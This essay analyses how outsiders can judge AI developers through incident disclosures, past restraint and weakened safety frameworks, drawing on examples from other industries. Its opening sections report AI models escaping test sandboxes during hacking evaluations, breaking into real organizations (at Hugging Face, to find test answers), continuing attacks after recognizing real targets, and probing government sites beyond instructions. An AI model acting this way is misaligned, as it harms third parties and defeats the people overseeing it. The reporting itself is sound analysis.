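On July 16, 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the activity came from its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

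Executives elsewhere in the industry quickly demanded more details, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quotes several experts who thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, but said it would publish a technical report after its review. The founder of the Midas Project thought the plain reading of the definition went against OpenAI, but conceded that the wording left room for argument. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had used would qualify.

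Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests with it. Anthropic found the cases on July 24 and published them on July 30. It had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

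Anthropic's disclosure of its incidents is a very clear case of voluntary honesty, because the company might have kept them quiet for years. OpenAI, by contrast, would have run a large risk by staying silent, because its victim had already announced the break-in and was investigating it.

Anthropic also used the announcement to argue its case. It listed several ways in which the incidents differed from OpenAI's, and argued that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This argument has some merit, since Claude used access that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier. But in all four runs at one organization, an older Claude model recognized that the target was real and kept attacking it. Anthropic's search was also incomplete, which can make even an honest report wrong. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth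 Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later disclosed another break-in, from January, that it had missed because it overlooked a separate batch of records.

Google's models had broken into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Google said it contacted the affected companies, but it did not tell the public. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published the story. Google also said its testing partner had since changed its procedures. Google's model had stopped each time it identified the target as real, which was better than Claude's behaviour in some cases.

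The full headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) says "for months", which is a little harsh because seven or eight weeks passed between Irregular's notice and the newspaper story. Google could also argue that the people who needed to know already knew, and that Anthropic had already made the underlying fault public. But anyone comparing developers in August would have seen that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to something similar and Google had not, and could easily have concluded, wrongly, that Google had been more careful.

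None of this could have affected the grades in the *AI Safety Index*. The reviewers gave all three leaders a C+ for assessing risk, using evidence that ended on June 3. By then Claude had broken into at least one real system, Gemini had broken into three, and a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed what the team saw in late May, and says that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July did not recognize its significance. Outsiders would probably never have discovered this themselves. The disclosure is a reason to think less of OpenAI's monitoring and somewhat better of its reporting, especially as two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings on the same day.

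In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had found more cases and was setting up a new process for staff to report safety problems. A list of admitted incidents would be nearly useless for comparing the four developers, because nobody knows how hard each company searched. A developer that never tested its models for hacking, for example, would have had no accident of this sort to report. Such a list would now make OpenAI look the worst of the four and Meta, with one break-in, look the best.

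Hospitals have the same difficulty. In the 1990s, the researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-run teams to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Most likely, nurses on those teams felt able to admit mistakes that nurses on other teams hid.

An outsider who judges developers by the incidents they publish could be badly misled. Suppose a careful developer has two incidents a year and finds and publishes both, while a careless one has eight, notices four, and publishes one. The careless developer would have four times as many incidents but half as many in its public record.

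A company that understands this has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose it loses 10 units of trust by admitting an incident and 30 if it is caught hiding one. If the chance of being caught is *p*, staying silent loses it 30*p* on average, so admitting the incident is better only when *p* is above one third. For Anthropic in July the chance was probably lower than that, which makes its disclosure more impressive, unless it expected to gain more from looking honest than it lost from the incidents. Google's chance was surely higher, because Irregular and the three companies knew what had happened and reporters had begun asking every developer the same question.

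The reporters' question also mattered because it showed that outsiders knew there might be something to tell. Grossman and Milgrom's argument that silence means bad news holds only if outsiders know that a company has news. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that when they don't, a company with bad news can pass for one with no news. Before July 2026, hardly anyone would have thought to ask a developer whether its tests had broken into strangers' computers. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which told other developers about their own incidents. Each disclosure made it harder for the next company to appear to have had no incidents.

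If outsiders respond to an early, detailed admission in a way that harms the company by 3 instead of 10, admitting an incident also becomes the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is above one in ten. They can do this without forgiving the incident. For example, they can mark a developer down for letting its models escape and still believe its next report more readily than a competitor's silence. The *AI Safety Index* added an indicator this year for major incidents and how companies respond to them, and its reviewers can weigh it as they like. If they only count incidents in the next edition, they will reward the developer that made the least effort to find them.

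## Whether past restraint predicts future restraint

Outsiders can learn something from incident reports about how a developer tests its models and how honest it is, but little about whether it would hold back a dangerous model at great expense. To judge that, they mostly look at the few occasions when the developer gave up speed, revenue or capability for safety, and assume it would do so again. How strongly such an occasion supports that assumption depends mainly on whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same.

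### Cheap acts and costly ones

Suppose an observer starts at even odds on whether a developer is principled or an opportunist that is careful only while it pays. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, the observer multiplies those odds by how much likelier the act is from one kind of company than from the other:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(act | principled) / P(act | opportunist).

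A weak signal is an act that both principled and opportunistic developers would almost certainly perform, such as publishing a page of safety principles. If a principled developer always does this and an opportunist does it 95% of the time, one such act raises the probability that a developer is principled from 50% to about 51%. An opportunist would perform ten such acts in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so ten acts raise the probability from 50% to 1/1.6, or about 63%.

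An opportunist would usually avoid a signal that is hard to fake, such as joining a programme that expels pretenders. If a developer is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, and a sincere one would always send such a signal while an opportunist would do so only 20% of the time, then seeing it once raises the chance that the developer is sincere from 50% to about 83%. It would take more than thirty easily faked acts to raise that chance as much.

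In practice, even 63% is too high, because the calculation treats the ten acts as independent. A company with a good communications department will publish the principles, sign the pledge and send someone to the summit for the same reason. If an opportunist that performs the first act is certain to perform the other nine, ten acts are no stronger evidence than one, and the chance stays at 51%. Similarly, two independent costly acts would raise the chance to 96%, but if a single selfish motive would produce both, the chance stays at 83%.

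A principled developer may also decline to perform the costly act, perhaps because it honestly believes its model is safe. If it would perform the act only half the time, seeing the act raises the chance that the developer is principled to 71% instead of 83%, and not seeing it lowers that chance to 38%.

A company's sacrifice should be judged by what it expected to lose when it decided. If a company shelves a product that everyone expects to flop, the sacrifice is small even if the product would have earned billions, and an opportunist could easily have done the same. A company that risks its largest contract and keeps it through luck has shown more, though it lost nothing. Expected losses are easy to misjudge in hindsight with AI, where a model that looked like a curiosity one year could look like the start of an industry the next.

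### Companies that reported themselves

Very few developers have had to choose between safety and a large profit, so it helps to look at industries with more companies and longer records. Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. The companies must also keep auditing themselves. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, argue that this is a costlier signal than signing a code of conduct. The audits cost money, and a company with worse violations to hide may not want to draw a regulator's attention.

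Toffel and Short studied factories and other facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. They matched each one that had reported itself with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. This gave them 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves. Toffel and Short compared the number of abnormal releases, such as leaks from ruptured tanks, before and after the report for those facilities that had to publish their toxic emissions.

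Releases at the self-reporting facilities fell by 20% relative to the others, or about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. But the fall was 23% at facilities with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the year of the report or the two years before it. At facilities with a worse record, the estimated fall was 7%, which could easily have been chance. The difference between the two groups just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is only suggestive. In the final version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that self-reporting companies in general had improved both their compliance with the law and their environmental performance.

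Companies may have risked less by reporting their own violations than it seems. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big field, small potatoes* (2004) compared self-reported violations with those that EPA inspectors found, and the typical self-reported one was relatively minor. They were also more likely to involve reporting failures and less likely to involve emissions. A company could look cooperative by disclosing a missing form while concealing a leaking tank.

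If many companies had done that, though, accidental releases should not have fallen. A better objection is that facilities reported these releases themselves, and inspectors visited the self-reporting ones 17% less often afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore be a change in what facilities reported. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes Short's later research, which found that companies kept their promises to police themselves only under certain conditions, and that monitoring by regulators worked better than warnings. Even the most encouraging evidence about voluntary honesty comes from companies that regulators could still inspect.

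### Good deeds before bad ones

Other research suggests the opposite. Ormiston and Wong's *License to Ill* (2013) tracked the conduct of 49 companies from the 2002 Fortune 500 list whose chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage. It found that good conduct, such as charitable giving, tended to precede bad conduct, and that the pattern was stronger where the chief executive cultivated a moral image. Nealon, in a summary for the University of California, puts the rate at roughly one harmful act for every five good ones.

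Ormiston and Wong attribute their result to moral licensing, the idea that people who have done something good feel entitled to a lapse. A manager at an AI developer who has just delayed one model might similarly feel that the company has earned the right to hurry the next. But 49 companies is a small sample, and the result could have more ordinary explanations. A large company with many businesses does more of everything, good and bad. A company that expects trouble may also start giving to charity before the trouble becomes public, in which case the good deed does not cause the bad one.

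Reitmaier, Schultze and Vollmer (2024) found something similar in a larger study, *Corporate responsibility and corporate misbehavior*, which examined the world's 500 largest companies by revenue, mainly between 2003 and 2013. After adjusting for size and industry, companies that voluntarily published social responsibility reports had more misconduct both before and after doing so. The same was true of clothing companies that signed an agreement on working conditions after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh. The study measured misconduct from critical media coverage, and journalists may look harder at companies that promote themselves as responsible, which could account for part of the result. Still, it is hard to read the study as support for trusting a company because it publishes such a report.

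*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) examined a rating agency's scores for 588 large American companies from 1991 to 2003. Companies with more environmental "concerns", such as substantial emissions or trouble with regulators, had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. Environmental "strengths", such as recycling or good communications, did not predict either.

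These findings fit the Bayesian example quite well. Any company can start a recycling programme, but few would choose to report their own violations, and it is hard to fake either a long list of penalties or the absence of one. Nobody has tested whether the studies' results differ because some acts expose a company to more loss than others, and the studies also differ in many other ways. Still, together they give little reason to treat a developer's good works as evidence of future restraint, and some reason to look for acts that exposed it to a loss.

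### Boeing's record and the 737 MAX

Boeing had a far longer safety record than any AI developer. It had been building the 737 since the 1960s, and the generation that entered service in the late 1990s had one of the lowest fatal accident rates of any airliner. Then two nearly new aircraft of the next generation, the 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused MCAS, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals, to push the nose down repeatedly.

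Airlines reasonably relied on Boeing's record, which covered many years of flights, but Boeing had earned that record under different conditions. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320, and in 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft. Boeing then set aside plans for a new aircraft and updated the 737 instead. A main selling point was that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training on the new version. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training. Anyone at Boeing who drew attention to MCAS, the new version's flight-control software, therefore risked losing the company a lot of money. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the software. The agency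 had already delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees.

Many critics trace the failure to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, which they say gave financial managers power over engineers. This is difficult to prove, but engineers had designed the admired 737s of the 2000s before the merger, so those aircraft would have kept flying safely and improving Boeing's record even if the company had already changed for the worse. A company's safety record can therefore lag years behind the decisions that will determine its future safety.

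Boeing is a hard case for anyone who trusts reputation, because most of the conditions that should have kept it careful were present. Airliner crashes are public, investigators trace their causes, and customers can buy from another manufacturer. The MAX disaster cost the company more than $20 billion. An outsider could not have known about MCAS in 2015, but the rivalry with Airbus was front-page news and a good reason to check the new aircraft as if a less familiar company had built it. Such a check might have found nothing wrong, since many companies come under pressure without cutting corners.

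### What AI developers have given up

The best-known acts of restraint in AI differ widely in what the developer expected to lose, whether it had another motive, and whether anyone else could confirm its account.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the complete model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it had no product to sell, and the warning brought it far more publicity than an ordinary release would have. Outsiders could easily confirm that the full weights were missing but had more trouble judging the danger, although two young researchers outside the company rebuilt the model that August with about $50,000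 worth of computing. From 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model. Withholding weights was no longer much of a sign of caution, because it had become a way to make money.

Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to do more safety work and partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic did not release Claude until the following March. The delay looks enormously expensive in hindsight, but Anthropic could hardly have known that at the time, since OpenAI itself presented ChatGPT as a research preview and was surprised by its success. Anthropic might also have waited for practical reasons, because it was a young company with few staff and limited computing power. Outsiders can confirm part of the story from a paper Anthropic published in April 2022 on training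 a chatbot of this kind, but they have only the word of Anthropic's own people for why it waited.

By April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a leading model was clearly worth a lot of money. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, the company gave access to selected organizations, many of them responsible for important software, and gave up sales to everyone else. But an opportunistic company might have done the same. Criminals using the model could have ruined Anthropic's reputation, a large model takes scarce chips to run, and withholding a product as too powerful for general sale is unusually effective advertising. The selected organizations could at least confirm that the model was as capable as Anthropic said. By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing some models to chosen partners first, according to Axios'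 *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). As this becomes normal practice, outsiders can learn less from it about any one company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its contract, worth up to $200 million, was a small part of its business. But the Pentagon had also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep Claude out of military contractors' work for the department. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon carried out the threat. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

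Here the other party to the dispute confirmed the refusal and penalized Anthropic for it, so the evidence for both doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic also gained admirers, and downloads of its app jumped, which an opportunistic company might have foreseen. If an opportunistic company would have refused three times in ten and a principled one always, the refusal raises the probability that Anthropic is principled from 50% to 77%. But Anthropic was refusing a customer's terms, which is different from keeping a finished model off the market while competitors sell theirs.

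### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses are closer to the fourth task, holding a dangerous model back. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It acted after its models broke into Hugging Face and after early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

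The pause was narrower than some of the coverage implied. The summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) refers to OpenAI "pausing frontier training efforts", but smaller-scale training and some work on Astra continued. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only figure it gave was for new monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. By September 11, less than four weeks after the announcement, the company had launched GPT-6 Astra.

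OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and according to Axios, Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have followed without a pause, though he considered it a legitimate effort. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have frightened investors. It had also promised in its own framework to halt at the Critical level. If an opportunist in this position would have paused half the time, the pause raises the chance that OpenAI acted on principle to about 67%.

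OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, although President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Three days after the pause, OpenAI also delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

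The delay came the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, which would have been a natural place to launch the model, so it probably hurt OpenAI more than a quiet delay in another month would have. It also came the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when it was useful to look responsible. A shortage of chips is another possible motive. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could free chips to serve paying customers. This motive fits September better than August, when Astra was not yet on sale.

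The same run of incidents, worried staff and upcoming share sale could explain both the August and September pauses, so they are not two independent pieces of evidence. The delay of GPT-6.1 adds more evidence, because OpenAI kept a finished product from customers who were ready to pay for it.

Outsiders could not observe the pause, because customers can tell when a product is missing but not whether a data centre is training a model. Condon places the decision to halt on September 25, whereas OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. There may be an innocent explanation, such as different teams stopping on different days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company said on October 23 that it had resumed training, about three weeks after the date it later gave for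 the end of the pause.

Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for caution, decided in August that it did not need to pause. It argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had worried OpenAI. If that was right, Anthropic had no reason to pause, and the decision should hardly count against it. Anyone who had relied on reputation to predict which company would pause first would have been wrong, but one case is too few to show that reputations are useless. Companies also tend to pause only after something has gone wrong, so one with better safeguards may have fewer chances to show restraint.

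### When a record carries forward

Past restraint is a better predictor of future restraint if the same people will make the decision. Two of those involved in OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later left to help found Anthropic, so that episode may be as informative about Anthropic as about OpenAI. Turnover at OpenAI continued in 2026, and Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems, was among the staff who had left by August. Suppose an observer is 83% sure that a company was principled, but thinks there is a 40% chance that it has since changed so much that 50% would be a fairer estimate. The observer should then be about 70% sure that the company is principled now (0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 50%).

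A developer's incentives may change even if its executives stay. OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2. Once a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, the same executives will have to explain an expensive delay to shareholders who may have bought in expecting rapid growth. Written rules and an independent board could help restraint last longer if they can withstand pressure from those shareholders.

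Past restraint is also a better predictor when the future task is similar. The facilities Toffel and Short studied reported environmental violations and then had fewer environmental accidents, and similar audits could help both to find violations and to prevent accidents. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is good evidence that it would turn down another customer who wanted the same thing. It is weaker evidence that the company would delay its best model for six months, and almost no evidence that its tests would find a hidden danger.

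Similar stakes are probably the hardest condition to meet. Most companies would give up something for safety, but not everything. Suppose the most a developer would give up is equally likely to be $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion. If it gives up $10 million, an observer can rule out the lowest limit. The chance that it would give up $100 million then rises from one half to two thirds, but the chance that it would give up $1 billion rises only from one quarter to one third. Similarly, if a developer has accepted a delay of a few weeks, outsiders have good reason to expect that it would accept another, but not that it would wait a year while its competitors sold something better.

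## What competition does to safety promises

A developer that accepts a delay of a few weeks may still refuse one that would make it lose its place among the leaders. Between 2023 and 2025, the main AI developers tried to remove that doubt by promising in their safety frameworks to stop if a model became too dangerous. As competition grew, they weakened several of these promises or made them depend on what rivals did. Research on older industries suggests that outsiders should have expected something like this, though the evidence is more mixed than critics of competition tend to assume.

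### When the customer wants leniency

A company that sells bonds pays a credit rating agency to judge how likely it is to repay them. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company wants a high rating while investors need an accurate one. Moody's and S&P, which long dominated the business, routinely responded to this concern by saying that nobody would pay for their ratings if investors stopped believing them.

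A third agency, Fitch, then grew from roughly a tenth of the corporate market in the mid-1990s to about a third a decade later, partly by buying competitors. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used the fact that Fitch gained more in some industries than in others to test how competition affected the two older agencies. Where Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. A one-standard-deviation rise in its share went with ratings that were between a tenth and half of a step higher, where one step is the distance from A to A+. The ratings also matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and became worse at predicting which companies would default, which should not have happened if the borrowers had simply become safer.

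The economics of reputation would predict this. In the earlier example, a company with a 50% chance of being caught refused any shortcut worth less than 45. If new rivals halve its earnings, it refuses only those worth less than 22.5. Competition can also make a shortcut more valuable, because a generous rating may keep a client who would otherwise go to Fitch.

Garages that test cars face a similar temptation. Drivers in New York State must have their cars' emissions tested, and they can choose among private garages, whose prices the state caps. Drivers want their cars to pass, though an honest test would benefit everyone who breathes the air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they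 had failed. The study was observational, so the higher pass rates may partly reflect garages clustering where people look after their cars. But the lost customers show why strict testing would be expensive for a garage with many competitors nearby.

Other economists dispute the result on credit ratings. Fitch may have done well in certain industries for reasons that also affected the ratings there. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for these hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government ratings is mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators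 weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. That is consistent with what happened at the American nuclear reactors that stayed as safe as before, under inspection, when their new owners had to compete.

In a model by Thanassoulis (2022), a market with many small firms can stay free of misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specializing. An AI developer might specialize by selling to banks and hospitals that will pay more for a careful supplier.

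Less competition does not guarantee more care either. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed on the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. A large tank takes up luggage space, and the agreement let each company fit a small one without worrying that a rival would advertise a cleaner car. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the arrangement. An agreement among AI developers on safety standards could also set those standards too low.

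Competition seems to do the most damage when paying customers want leniency and that leniency harms other people. An AI developer's customers want a model that keeps their data private and doesn't delete their files, so competition may well improve both. But few would pay extra for a developer to withhold a model because it might help a stranger make a weapon. If the older industries are a guide, promises to hold back dangerous models should weaken first.

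### Promises to stop

In 2018, before it had a product, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" as developers came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most valuable work better than people. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project and start helping it if that project got close to AGI first.

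Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of danger and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

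Three months later, OpenAI published a framework under which it would continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower, which ruled out "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, agreed to set limits on risk. They promised that in the extreme case they would choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those limits, with no exception for what rivals were doing.

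Exceptions of that kind soon appeared in the companies' documents. In a footnote added to its policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would also admit publicly how dangerous the situation was and press the US government to act.

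Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included the option to "put on hold further deployment or development" if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This was a reasonable argument, at least about security, because guarding one company's model weights does society little good if a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from another company.

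In April 2025, OpenAI also reserved the right to change its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The article described the change as a sign of pressure to release models quickly.

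Meta made its promise depend on rivals in a less obvious way. Under its February 2025 framework, which it replaced in April 2026, a model was "Critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The definition makes sense, because withholding a model does little good if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But as other developers' models improved, fewer of Meta's could meet this definition, so its promise to stop would cover fewer models even if its wording stayed the same.

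Most of these promises were also vague about when a company would have to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of the frameworks. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation, gave none more than 35%. One of the most common failings was not naming a specific capability at which the company would pause.

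### Version 3

In February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy and gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models, public safety goals, and safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. It would still delay development if it judged that it was clearly ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

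Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company argued in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also had practical reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped, and no company could protect its weights from the most capable states without government help.

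Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, gave a more detailed defence in an online post. He thought the old policy had worked well where its demands were difficult but achievable, such as when it pushed the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. But he thought requirements that no single company could meet gave staff a reason to interpret the rules generously or to work on whatever would satisfy the text. This argument is serious because a rule that a company is almost certain to abandon protects nobody, and may make the company's risk assessments less honest in the meantime.

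Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A company that crosses a fixed threshold at least has to explain why it is carrying on. Critics can also point out that Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise in 2023, so the argument against pausing alone applied then too. The main changes since then were that rivals and governments had not followed as Anthropic had hoped, and that the promise was closer to requiring it to give something up.

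### Broken, revised and conditional promises

A company breaks a promise only if it acts against that promise while it is in force, though critics often call all these changes broken promises. OpenAI probably broke its promise of 20% of computing power for its superalignment team, if the people who spoke to *Fortune* were right. Anthropic revised its pause promise through an amendment procedure that had been in the policy from the start, and there is no clear evidence that it trained a model the old version would have forbidden. OpenAI's promise on high-risk models became conditional in April 2025, so OpenAI could relax a safeguard after a rival's release without breaking the promise, provided it followed the steps it had set out.

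Revising a safety promise can still let down people who relied on it. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which presented policies like Anthropic's as a better route to a pause than an open letter. Someone might have taken a job at the company, or decided a law was unnecessary, because of the promise. If trust is reliance on a commitment, as Katherine Hawley argues, that person would have grounds for complaint even though Anthropic followed its own procedure for revising the policy.

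Whether a company broke a promise, revised it, or made it conditional also affects what outsiders should believe next. A broken promise is a reason to doubt what the company says it is doing now. After a revision, outsiders may still believe the company's account of what it does now, but they should discount what it says it will do when competitive pressure grows. With a conditional promise, they need to know who decides whether the condition holds. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable to its own, although it can't see most of what the rival does and would benefit from judging those safeguards inadequate.

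### The argument for staying in the race

Most of these changes stem from a belief that a careful company does more good by competing than by stopping. Sam Altman made an early version of this argument in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, some months before they announced OpenAI. He doubted that anyone could prevent the development of AI, and wrote that if it was coming anyway, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to build it first.

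In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how its builders behave, and that Anthropic could make that danger smaller than it would be if the company had never existed. This argument holds only if rivals will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, those rivals will be less careful, Anthropic's good influence will outweigh the harm it does by speeding up the race, and Anthropic will stay careful while it competes.

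An invented example shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that without the careful company, a careless one will build the most powerful AI, with a 10% risk of disaster. The careful company would build it with a 4% risk, and has a 30% chance of getting there first if it competes. Competing then lowers the overall risk to 8.2% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 4%). But a strong new competitor also makes every developer hurry. If the haste raises each developer's risk by more than about 22%, competing increases the overall risk. If the careful company's example also persuades the careless companies to reduce their risk from 10% to 9%, competing still lowers the overall risk as long as haste raises each developer's risk by less than a third.

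The premise about rivals is plausible for any single company. No American developer could have kept Moonshot from building Kimi K3 by stopping its own work. But if every leading developer reasons this way, they all continue because of each other. This reasoning has also led people to start several of the rival companies. Altman and Musk co-founded OpenAI because they wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 after criticizing OpenAI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race.

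How much less careful the rivals are depends on which ones would benefit if Anthropic stopped. Many of its customers and researchers would presumably go to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the *AI Safety Index* graded only slightly below Anthropic, so the change might be small. It would be much larger if xAI or a careless newcomer took Anthropic's place. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first, but that is a reason for somebody in a democracy to stay ahead, not necessarily Anthropic.

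Amodei calls the good influence a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works through recruiting. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about how much it matters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which is some public evidence of the influence. But exceptions that apply when rivals are careless spread about as fast. Anthropic added one in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. The timing doesn't prove copying, but a company that others imitate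 should expect them to notice when it loosens its rules too.

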